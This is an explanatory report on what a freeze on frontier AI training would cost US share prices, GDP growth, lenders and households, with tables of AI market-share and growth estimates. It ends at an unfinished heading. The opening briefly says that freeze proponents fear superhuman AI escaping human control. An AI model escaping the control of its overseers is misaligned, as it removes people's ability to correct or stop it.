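# What a freeze on frontier AI training would cost US stock markets and AI investment

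## What a freeze would stop and how the loss would spread

A frontier training freeze is a binding halt or cap on training AI models more capable than today's best, while existing models stay in use. No government has ordered one. Most people who propose it fear that AI far more capable than humans would escape human control, and they want time to learn how to build such systems safely. The United States would lose heavily because it is home to leading AI labs (the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic) and to the hyperscalers, the largest buyers of data-center capacity (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). How much it would lose depends first on what the freeze forbids.

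### Training and inference

To train a model, a lab runs huge quantities of data through thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model to serve users. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run a copy of it. Serving millions of customers takes many copies, so inference fills data centers too.

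A freeze would stop the training of stronger models but not the use of existing ones. Labs could stop building anything stronger and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode for a general audience. The most detailed draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants AI development halted, would also allow this. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that people could keep using every model that predates the agreement, however much computing went into it. Ordinary cloud computing (email, payroll, bank records) runs mostly on other kinds of chips and would continue.

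A freeze on training could also stop inference, at a far higher cost. Governments that bind each other to a freeze need to check that the other side's chips are not secretly being used to train models. If they cannot trust the monitoring, Barnett notes, their last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off.

### Three designs

The narrowest design is a training cap, which bans any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing, usually measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a "Compute Pause Button". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full version of MIRI's draft treaty, sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. The treaty would also ban post-training,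 the later rounds that refine a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

These are low limits. A run at the cap costs about a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as much computing as the cap allows. Under such a cap, a lab could not repeat its past runs. A government could instead set the cap much higher, just above the largest run to date, and block only the next generation of models.

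A cap on computing alone would only partly limit AI capabilities, because computing is just one of the things that make models better. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects better data and algorithms to keep raising capabilities under a cap. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the cap would match one that needs 27 times as much computing today, so their treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of a lab delaying one big training run by six weeks while its research continues. In the model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later. Lifland thinks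 the model may slightly understate the delay, but the result still indicates that much of the progress comes from research.

A research halt therefore takes away the computing that labs use for experiments as well as for the big runs. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, suggests a simple way to enforce it. The government would require labs to use all their computing to serve outside customers and to leave idle whatever they could not sell. (A milder version reserves 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.) The stricter rule would not remove chips from the economy but would push them all into inference, where they can earn money at once, though nobody knows whether customers would buy that much extra computing at close to today's prices.

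The broadest design, the construction halt in the table, combines a research halt with a ban on new data centers. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to ban building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country. The ban would last until lawmakers enact broad rules for AI and expressly lift it, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. Most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). It has since gained ground, and in November leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). A moratorium alone would not freeze training, since labs could go on training in the data centers they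 already have.

| Design | What stops | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Training runs above a set amount of computing | Smaller runs, experiments, inference, new data centers |
| Research halt | All frontier training and experiments | Inference, new data centers |
| Construction halt | All frontier training and experiments, and new data centers | Inference in existing data centers |

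Extending a freeze from research to data-center construction would do much more harm to the economy. Semafor's *View* argues that today's models could feed years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped now, but only with more data-center capacity to run them. A halt to construction would cut off that growth.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which differs from all three. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

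### Four channels into the economy

A freeze would affect share prices first, probably within minutes. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price moves as soon as investors change their minds about those profits. The usual measure of a company's total value is its market capitalization, which the SEC, the US securities regulator, defines as the current share price times the number of shares. *Market Cap Explained*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, gives the example of a company with 5 million shares at $20 each, worth $100 million. If news of a freeze cut the share price to $15, the company would be worth $75 million, even though its staff and machines had not changed.

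The loss then reaches people who have nothing to do with AI. Households that own shares, often through a pension account, feel poorer and spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. Suppose a household with $500,000 in shares loses a fifth of that, or $100,000. If it cuts its spending by three cents a year for each dollar lost (a figure chosen only for illustration), local shops and restaurants take in $3,000 less a year.

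The second channel is spending on construction and equipment, which counts toward gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year for final use. When a baker turns $1 of flour into a $4 loaf, GDP counts only the $4 loaf, because its price already includes the flour. Data centers also count as final products, so canceling one lowers GDP directly, except for any money that would have gone to imported chips.

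Economists track this with growth contributions, the percentage points of GDP growth that come from one category of spending. In an example from BEA, the federal agency that compiles the figures, GDP grew 3.6% in late 2003, and consumer spending contributed 2.2 points of that. If consumer spending had stayed flat, GDP would have grown 1.4%.

The measure depends on the change in spending, not its level. In an economy of $1,000, for example, a rise in data-center building from $20 to $30 adds one percentage point to growth. If building stays at $30 the next year, it adds nothing, even though that is still a boom by normal standards. If it falls back to $20, it subtracts about a point. A freeze could therefore slow the economy just by stopping the increase in building, even if work continued at every construction site.

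A construction halt would force companies to build less. Under the other two designs the decision would stay with them, and analysts disagree about whether they would cut back. "If we see AI development slow, that means capex is likely to slow," Anthony Saglimbene of the financial firm Ameriprise said in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Capex is capital spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and power equipment. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" because current models would go on serving customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, by the investment manager Invesco, traces the demand for computing to improving models and growing adoption. It describes a slowdown as a threat to the first, but adds that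 the two reinforce each other. Some customers sign up today because they expect next year's model to be better, and AI companies would lose part of that business under a freeze. All three sources were discussing a slowdown, and a binding freeze would presumably have a larger effect.

Debt is the third channel. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but it does not by itself leave anyone unable to pay a bill. When a borrower loses income, however, it may default and leave its lender with a loss. Suppose a developer borrows $800 million to build a $1 billion data center and rents it to an AI lab. If the lab stops paying because a freeze means it no longer needs the space for training, and the building sells for $600 million, the lender loses $200 million. Lenders with losses like that become more cautious and charge more, which raises borrowing costs even for companies with no interest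 in AI, such as a furniture maker.

Purchase commitments make the strain worse. These are contracts to pay for future computing, leases or energy, often whether or not the buyer uses them, so a company's income can shrink while its bills stay the same. The biggest technology companies used to pay for their AI projects out of their own cash, but NDTV reports that this cash is running short and that they increasingly borrow. A research halt would still leave the labs with customers whose fees can cover the rent, whereas a construction halt would leave half-finished sites that earn nothing while interest on them is due.

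The fourth channel, the slowest and maybe well the largest, is the loss of output that better models would have made possible. Scher and colleagues count forgone benefits among the costs of their plan. Finke assumes that governments negotiating such a treaty would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in GDP growth. Small differences in growth compound. An economy of $100 that grows 2% a year reaches about $122 after ten years, and at 3% it reaches about $134. If a freeze lowered growth from 3% to 2%, the country would produce 9% less in the tenth year than it could have.

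Nobody knows whether one point is the right number. The length of the freeze also matters. A two-year pause would mostly postpone the gains, while Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt that could last decades. Some of the gains would come even during a freeze if Semafor and 80,000 Hours are right that people have hardly begun to use existing models, though neither estimates how large those gains would be.

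### Why a trillion dollars of shares is not a trillion dollars of output

Headlines about a freeze will tend to compare market capitalization with GDP. This is misleading because market capitalization measures wealth at one moment, while GDP measures output over a year.

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $100 billion a year indefinitely. If they want a 5% return, they will pay $2 trillion for it, since 5% of $2 trillion is $100 billion. If a freeze convinces them that the company will earn only $50 billion a year, its value drops to $1 trillion. The $1 trillion loss reflects the missing profits from all future years, while the profit missing in any single year is $50 billion. Profits may not fall at all in the first year if the lost profits were to come from models that nobody has trained yet.

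Value can also fall without any change in expected profits. If the same investors get nervous and want a 10% annual return instead of 5%, they will pay half as much for the same $100 billion a year. Profit may also move from shareholders to customers, as when a chipmaker has to cut its prices after a freeze.

The lost trillion immediately reduces output mostly through the wealth effect. At the illustrative rate of three cents on the dollar, spending falls by $30 billion a year, about 0.1% of a roughly $30 trillion economy.

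The damage could exceed the fall in share prices, because companies capture only part of the value of what they make. A drug that a better model would have discovered might be worth far more to patients than to shareholders, and its absence would not show up in any share price. Bad loans can also spread losses well beyond the companies whose shares fell. But the first and fourth channels overlap, because share prices already include the future profits that a freeze would prevent. Adding the fall in the stock market to the forgone output counts those profits twice.

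### The central question

These losses are all absolute, meaning they compare a country under a freeze with the same country without one. (Stocks could also fall without a freeze. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, warned in August 2026 that the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index, could fall by as much as half if AI spending fails to pay off, NDTV reports.) Governments also care about relative gains, which are improvements in their position compared with a rival's, even if both end up worse off. A freeze may cost the leading country more than any other and still protect its lead, so the central question is whether keeping that lead is worth the loss.

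Chinese AI models trail American ones by about seven months, according to the estimate that Finke uses. Whether a freeze would protect that lead depends partly on whom it binds. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in around six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is less pessimistic about a slowdown. It argues that Chinese labs owe much of their speed to following closely behind American ones, and would trail by 13 to 14 months without that help. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to follow, so the United States would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it. However, that analysis concerns a partial slowdown. If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs would have a fixed target and unlimited time to reach it.

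Scher and colleagues want a freeze that binds both countries, but they list among its drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Such a freeze may seem safer for the United States as the leader, since neither country could overtake the other by training new models and the United States would keep the better ones.

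## How much US stock-market value is tied to AI

How far a freeze could push share prices down depends on how much of the market consists of AI companies. Most counts use the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US companies, weighted by market capitalization. Figures in Compare the Cloud's *AI-Linked Companies Now Account for 62% of S&P 500 Market Cap* imply that the index was worth roughly $68 trillion in July 2026, so 1% of it was worth about $680 billion.

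### Which companies count

Economists at JPMorgan used the shortest list, 30 stocks that the bank's equity analysts had picked. Those stocks made up about 44% of the index in October 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Sherwood News. The analysts counted AI stocks broadly, including Apple and Tesla as well as Nvidia and Microsoft, as Li reports in *JPMorgan Says 30 AI Stocks Added $5 Trillion to U.S. Household Wealth*.

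Goldman Sachs arrived at almost the same number. The companies it counts as AI-linked, which include chipmakers, cloud providers and the large internet platforms, made up close to 45% of the index in April 2026, investingLive reports. Their share was about 25% when ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

The most recent count is a little higher. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, put 41 companies at 48.7% on October 11. The list follows a classification by JPMorgan market strategist Michael Cembalest. It has 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment.

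BestBrokers, a website that compares brokers, reviewed every company in the index and labeled 218 of them AI-linked. Together they make up 62% of the index's value. According to Compare the Cloud, a company qualifies if AI is a material part of its products, infrastructure role, strategy or "investment thesis", but not if it merely uses AI in the office. A core group of 58 companies that build AI chips, models, software and security tools makes up 47% of the index's value, according to BestBrokers.

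| Who counted | Date | Companies | Share of the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan economists | October 2025 | 30 | 44% |
| Goldman Sachs | April 2026 | Chipmakers, cloud providers, platforms | About 45% |
| BestBrokers, core | July 2026 | 58 | 47% |
| BestBrokers, all | July 2026 | 218 | 62% |
| Bianco | October 2026 | 41 | 49% |

The lower four estimates agree because the same very large companies dominate all of them. Once a list includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, adding another 20 companies barely changes the total. BestBrokers' full count has 160 more companies than its core list, but they add only 15 percentage points. About six of those points come from energy and power companies, many of which would still sell electricity without AI.

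The 62% figure is also partly circular. If a company qualifies because investors buy it as an AI stock, the count measures what investors believe. That may be a fair guide to how the company's shares would move on news of a freeze, but it is much less useful for estimating how much business the company would lose. The label has also spread quickly. BestBrokers considered only 38 companies AI-linked in 2024. The mid-to-high 40s is the better estimate of the percentage of the market that is substantially involved in AI.

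That estimate may be slightly out of date. Bianco's count came five days after the index's record high on October 6, and AI stocks then fell for a month. Some, including Nvidia, have since recovered much of the loss.

### Comparison with the dot-com peak

A cruder measure, which doesn't require deciding what counts as an AI company, is the combined weight of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500. It was 39% in early November, up from about 36% two years before, according to finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026). Chase's *The 'Magnificent Seven' effect* (2026) puts it at about 38% in July, some 10 points more than the leaders of the dot-com era had. Not all of this weight is tied to AI, since the drugmaker Eli Lilly accounts for part of the recent rise.

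The other measure is the technology sector's share of the index, which reached a record 37% in mid-2026, according to Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?*. CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026) reports that the share was still above 35% after the autumn sell-off, higher than at the peak of the internet bubble in 2000. This measure understates AI in one important way, because Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are classified in other sectors.

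Bianco also compared the 41 companies with earlier booms on a Bank of America chart. Their share of the index is larger than the peak share of every boom on the chart except nineteenth-century railroads.

The comparison with 2000 is less alarming on price, however. Investors usually judge a share's price by its price-to-earnings ratio, which is the price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. CNA reports that in early November the technology sector traded at 17.1 times the profits analysts expected over the next year, slightly below the market as a whole and far below its ratio of 32 in October 2025. Nvidia traded at 16 times expected profits in September, about half its four-year average, according to NDTV.

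The companies at the top of the market are earning a great deal, and investors are not paying an unusual price for next year's profits. The danger is that the profits don't last. Ben Snider, Goldman's chief US equity strategist, concedes that "Even an 'average' multiple may be expensive if current earnings are unsustainable", according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs sees S&P 500 at 8,700*. Measured against a long-run average of past profits, US shares are above 40 times earnings, which had happened only once before, at the dot-com peak in 2000. This ratio is higher than the one based on next year's forecast because profits have risen so fast, and a freeze would test whether that rise was permanent.

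### Where the gains and profits came from

Between ChatGPT's release and September 2026, the S&P 500 rose 93%. NDTV reports that 20 companies, most of them AI-related, produced nearly three-quarters of the gain, and that Nvidia alone produced about 16% of it. More than half of the index's profit growth since the end of 2022 came from 19 companies tied to AI.

*Eye on the Market Outlook 2026* (Cembalest, 2026) attributes an even larger share of the profits to AI, but it counts more companies. Its 42 AI-related companies account for 65% to 75% of the index's profits and capital spending since ChatGPT's launch. AdvisorAnalyst's *'Smothering Heights'* (2026) reports that they account for a similar share of returns, and that without them US stocks would have done worse than those of Europe, Japan and China. In an earlier version of the JPMorgan analysis, the 29 companies directly in AI had risen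 181%, against 25% for companies with no AI link, according to Moneycontrol's *AI boom fuels 75% of S&P 500 gains since ChatGPT launch*.

Goldman Sachs (2026) expects companies that benefit from AI spending to supply about half of the index's earnings growth in both 2026 and 2027. Most of them sell chips, and the rest include hardware makers, industrial firms and utilities.

Part of the recent profit growth came from one-time investment gains at two very large companies. Earnings in the second quarter of 2026 were up almost 52% from a year earlier, but Gupta and Roberts (2026), in *U.S. earnings are exceptional. Stocks are playing catch-up*, put the increase at about 32% without those gains.

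Accounting rules also raise the index's combined reported profits. When Microsoft buys $10 billion of chips, Nvidia records the sale immediately, while Microsoft spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them, a practice called depreciation. Depreciation over five years would take $2 billion a year off Microsoft's profits. As long as purchases keep growing, the index's combined profits include the income from chip sales before most of the cost.

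Cambridge Associates estimates that the five hyperscalers could own close to $2 trillion of such equipment and buildings by 2030. Depreciated over five years, that would be about $400 billion a year, roughly the five companies' combined earnings in 2025. If a freeze led them to stop buying, their suppliers' profits would drop almost immediately, while the hyperscalers would keep depreciating their earlier purchases for years.

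Goldman Sachs strategist Kamakshya Trivedi wrote in November that AI has contributed more to market gains than to economic growth, so it is a bigger test for markets than for the economy. The finance site finanzen.net reports the remark in *Goldman Sachs sieht KI-Investitionstempo 2027 am Gipfel*.

### Why a company's full value overstates its exposure

Each of these counts includes either all of a company's value or none of it. JPMorgan's 44%, for example, includes Apple's whole value, even the part that comes from selling phones.

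Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple each made up 6% to 7% of the index in early November, but they depend on AI in different ways, as finanzen.ch's *NVIDIA-Aktie unter Druck* (2026) explains. Nvidia sells computing power, and its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year to $96.2 billion. Microsoft buys computing power, and its capital spending had also doubled, to $39.4 billion a quarter, while revenue at its cloud business Azure grew 48%. Apple has mostly stayed out of the AI race. It cut capital spending to $9 billion for the year, and its growth came from the iPhone.

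One remedy is to count each company's value in proportion to the share of its revenue that comes from AI. Few companies publish that share. According to AdvisorAnalyst, Microsoft was the only hyperscaler that disclosed any AI revenue at the start of 2026. The revenue shares in this example are therefore assumptions, chosen only to show how the method works.

| Company | Share of the S&P 500 | Assumed AI share of revenue | Share weighted by AI revenue |
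|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 6% | 90% | 5.4% |
| Microsoft | 6% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Apple | 7% | 5% | 0.35% |
| Total | 19% | | 7.25% |

AI accounts for 19% of the index, or about $13 trillion, if the three companies are counted in full. Weighting each company by the share of its revenue that comes from AI lowers the figure to a little over 7%, or about $5 trillion. Microsoft's AI share is a guess, but doubling it to 50% raises the weighted figure only to 8.75%.

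Revenue weighting can, however, understate how much of a company's value is tied to AI. Even if AI is a quarter of Microsoft's business today, investors may expect it to be half in ten years. Revenue weighting also ignores costs. If a freeze made Microsoft's next data centers pointless, Microsoft would keep the money it had planned to spend on them, while Nvidia would lose the sale and save much less.

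Another approach is to use Goldman's figures to estimate roughly how much these companies have gained since the boom began. Suppose the index was worth $100 in late 2022, with $25 of that in AI-linked companies. It then rose 93% to $193, and the AI-linked companies' share grew to 45%, or about $87. The other companies rose about 41%, from $75 to $106. If the AI-linked companies had risen at the same rate, they would have been worth $35. The other $52 of their value is about 27% of today's index, or some $18 trillion.

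This is also only an estimate, because some of the extra growth came from advertising, online shopping and phones, and some companies outside the AI group may owe part of their rise to AI. The figures also come from different months. Still, the calculation puts the AI-linked companies' share of the index's total gain at two-thirds, which is within Cembalest's range. It also suggests that even if a freeze wiped out everything the AI boom had added to these companies, the direct loss would be closer to a quarter of the index's value than to half.

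The size of the overall fall would also depend on the rest of the market. Bianco finds that the correlation between AI companies and others has turned slightly negative over the past year, meaning the two groups have tended to move in opposite directions. Investors who sold AI shares might then buy others, which would soften the fall. But this offset may not hold in a freeze, because a shock large enough to threaten lenders or household spending would hurt other companies too.

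### The AI labs outside the index

The companies that a freeze would hit most directly are missing from all of these counts. Anthropic was private until November 19, 2026, when it listed on the Nasdaq at a value of about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims, or $1.1 trillion without them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI is still private. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that it has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.4 trillion it first sought, and has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, listed in June at $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, but much of that value comes from its rocket and satellite businesses.

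According to Zoller's *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* (2026), a company must trade for 12 months and make a profit, both in its latest quarter and over the past four, before it can join the S&P 500, and the index's operator decided in June not to relax these rules for very large companies. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Other indexes admit companies sooner. SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 less than a month after its listing and made up 2.9% of it by November, according to MoneySense's *When will Anthropic be added to index ETFs?* (2026). Funds that track those indexes have to buy the shares, so ordinary savers are becoming owners of AI labs without choosing to.

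Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth $2.75 trillion at these prices, equal to about 4% of the value of the S&P 500. These values change quickly. Anthropic's shares rose from roughly $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At $110, the company would be worth close to $2 trillion. Unlike Apple or Microsoft, the two labs have no large older business, so nearly all of their value depends on AI, though their existing models would still earn money under a freeze.

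Adding the labs' value to the S&P 500 figures would count some of it twice, because companies in the index own stakes in the labs. EconoTimes reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron took part in a $26 billion sale of Anthropic shares at the time of the listing, and Sherwood News describes Amazon as a major investor. A fall in Anthropic's value would therefore affect the S&P 500 even while Anthropic stays outside the index.

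### Who owns the shares

American households held $67.8 trillion of stocks at the end of 2025, according to Federal Reserve data in Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). That was a record 33% of their total wealth, compared with about 27% at the dot-com peak. AI was a large part of the recent increase. JPMorgan's economists estimated that 30 AI-linked stocks had added $5.2 trillion to household wealth in one year, according to Axios' *JPMorgan* (2025).

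The richest tenth of households own about 87% of these stocks, leaving less than $9 trillion for everyone else. If 45% of household holdings are in AI-linked companies and those companies lost a fifth of their value, households would lose about $6.1 trillion, with the richest tenth losing $5.3 trillion and everyone else $0.8 trillion. Most of the direct loss from a freeze would thus fall on people who can afford it, although the wealth effect would pass part of it on to others.

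Losing the smaller sum could still do more harm, particularly to people about to retire. Many Americans save for retirement through a 401(k), an account they get through an employer. At Fidelity, a large provider of these accounts, about two-thirds of savers keep everything in target-date funds, according to UA.News' *Ten stocks account for 39% of S&P 500 capitalization*. These funds choose a mix of investments to suit the year a person plans to retire, and they often hold the same big technology stocks as an ordinary index fund. Someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund has about $29,000 of it in five companies. Traditional pension funds also hold shares, but they promise a fixed pension, so the employer or government behind the fund would normally have to cover a loss before retirees felt it.

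Foreigners own a large part of the US market, between $19 trillion and $22.5 trillion of shares at February 2026 prices, according to a chart in *Semiquincententacles* (Cembalest 2026), which shows no sign that they were withdrawing. Many own American AI companies through global funds. The ten largest US companies make up about a quarter of the MSCI All Country World Index, a standard index of world shares, according to Cambridge Associates. If foreigners hold AI-linked companies in the same proportion as the S&P 500 does, their stake in them is worth roughly $9 trillion to $10 trillion. Losses on that stake would not make Americans poorer, so a freeze would cost the United States less than the fall in US market capitalization.

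## How much US growth comes from data-center investment

Share prices depend on what investors expect AI to earn later, but building data centers adds to output now. Published estimates of how much it adds range from nearly all of US growth to nearly none. They differ mainly because only some economists subtract imported equipment, and because some count all spending on computers and software while others try to isolate the part due to AI.

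### How a data center enters GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up what households, businesses and governments spend on final products, then adding exports and subtracting imports. A new data center counts as business investment. Within this category, Panday and Gruenwald, writing for the research firm S&P Global, explain that the building is classed as a structure, the servers and cooling systems as equipment, and the software as intellectual property.

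The GDP calculation subtracts imports because its spending figures include goods made abroad. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data center in Virginia, with $250 million going to American work and materials and $750 million to imported servers. The $750 million is added as investment and subtracted as imports, so GDP rises by only the $250 million produced in the US.

The GDP calculation subtracts imports of AI hardware, but it also counts the same hardware as investment or as an addition to companies' stocks of goods. Without the hardware, both entries would disappear and GDP would be about the same. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, cites an estimate that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and mistakenly concludes that AI spending is holding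 the economy back.

A very large share of data-center spending buys foreign goods, which adds nothing to US GDP. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, put the share at about 75% in a November 2026 discussion, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and much of the server assembly takes place in Asia and Mexico (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% two years earlier, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*.

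The official figures may overstate how much of the value is foreign. The price of a server imported from Mexico includes Nvidia's profit, much of which pays for design work in California. In principle, the accounts should offset this by recording an export of services. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may miss some of that income, and that statisticians may also count some servers as short-lived supplies instead of investment. Both errors would make the boom's contribution to US output look smaller than it is.

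### How large the spending is

The national accounts don't list AI separately. One substitute is the capital spending that hyperscalers report to investors. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts this spending at 0.3% of US GDP in 2019 and 1.4% in 2025, and reports that analysts expect about 3% in every year from 2027 to 2029. The telecom boom of the late 1990s peaked at 1.2% of GDP, and the housing boom of the 2000s at 6.6%. For 2026, the consultancy Capital Economics expects spending of around $800 billion, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. That would be a little over 2.5% of a $30 trillion economy.

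These percentages compare the spending with GDP, but much of the money never becomes part of US GDP. It also pays for foreign servers, data centers in other countries, and things unrelated to AI. Amazon is usually the largest spender, but servers and networking gear made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). The percentages also leave out what other companies spend on data centers that they lease to the hyperscalers, a growing practice.

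The other common substitute is the national accounts' measure of investment in information-processing equipment and software, which was about 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025. It covers much more than AI, including office laptops, photocopiers and medical instruments, and software spending is about three times as large as spending on computers.

### Why estimates for 2025 ran from 92% to 20%

The best-known estimate uses that broad category. Furman calculated in September 2025 that information-processing equipment and software had produced 92% of GDP growth in the first half of the year, as Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, reported. Everything else together grew at an annualized rate of just 0.1%. (An annualized rate is what growth would come to over a full year at the quarter's pace.)

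The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't subtract imports. AI's share also looked very large because the economy grew slowly in the first half of 2025. A category that adds one percentage point accounts for nearly all of growth when the economy grows 1.1%, and for a quarter of it when the economy grows 4%.

Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy recalculated technology investment's contribution to growth after removing technology imports. This lowered the contribution for the first quarter of 2025 from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average at around 20% of growth over the nine months, although their quarterly figures work out to nearer 15%. Consumer spending contributed more than technology investment in all three quarters, and added 2.4 points in the third.

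Subtracting imports can distort the estimate for a single quarter. In early 2025, companies rushed to import computers before new tariffs took effect. A server counts as inventory, not equipment, while it is stored in a warehouse. Subtracting every imported computer from equipment spending therefore gives too low a figure while companies are stocking up and too high a figure when they install what they stored. An average over several quarters is more reliable.

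Carpinelli and colleagues also estimated the contribution from production, by adding up the output of computer makers, data processors and computer-services firms. These industries added about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth over the half-year. That is well above their estimate from spending, partly because it includes sales by existing data centers as well as spending on new ones. It also includes a lot of computing unrelated to AI.

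### The Federal Reserve staff estimate

Soto and colleagues built the most carefully documented measure, which counts software, data centers, power facilities, and computers with their accessories. Each category's contribution to GDP growth is its share of GDP in the previous quarter multiplied by its annualized growth rate, apart from a small correction for compounding. For example, a category that makes up 1% of GDP and grows at an annualized 40% adds 0.4 percentage points.

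Soto and colleagues then subtract only part of net computer imports, because households buy some foreign laptops and those never counted as investment. No statistic separates the two uses, so they estimate the investment share using capital goods as a share of all imported capital and consumer goods, excluding food and cars. If the country imported $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, they would subtract 60% of net computer imports. This probably subtracts too little and somewhat overstates AI's contribution, because a large part of the recent rise in computer imports has been servers for data centers.

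Axios reports that, by this method, data-center investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about 35%. Without subtracting 0.45 points for net computer imports, the contribution would have been 1.18 points, or 56% of growth. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) gives 0.63 points of 1.6% growth for the same quarter, apparently from an earlier version of the data.

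One quarter earlier, the same spending categories added 0.75 percentage points to growth and imports subtracted 0.61, leaving a net contribution of 0.14. The economy grew at an annualized rate of only 0.2% that quarter, according to a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). By these figures, AI's share of growth fell from around 70% in late 2025 to 35% in early 2026, even though its contribution in points rose fivefold. The contribution in points is a better guide than the share to how much growth a freeze could remove.

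The estimate also depends on the choice of categories. Soto and colleagues include power facilities, some of which serve ordinary factories and homes, and leave out communications equipment, some of which goes into data centers. They also count all software, including software unrelated to AI.

The share of growth attributed to AI depends on which investment is counted and whether imports are subtracted. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, compares several measures for the year to the second quarter of 2026. All information-processing equipment, software and data-center construction together made up 50.2% of growth, while computers and software alone made up 44%. Subtracting net imports of computers and chips left 36%. Knightley thinks even that is slightly too high, because some of the investment is ordinary office technology,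 and estimates about a third.

The highest recent figure comes from Slok, who calculated in November 2026 that AI investment had added roughly 1.3 percentage points to growth over three quarters in which the economy grew about 2% in total (Apollo, *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*). Slok did not subtract imports (Freedom Bunker, *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%*, 2026).

| Who estimated | Period | Imports subtracted | Share of growth |
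|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Yes | About 20% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Partly | 35% |
| Knightley, broad | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 50% |
| Knightley, narrow | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% |
| Slok | Three quarters, published November 2026 | No | 65% |

### Counting only what is above trend

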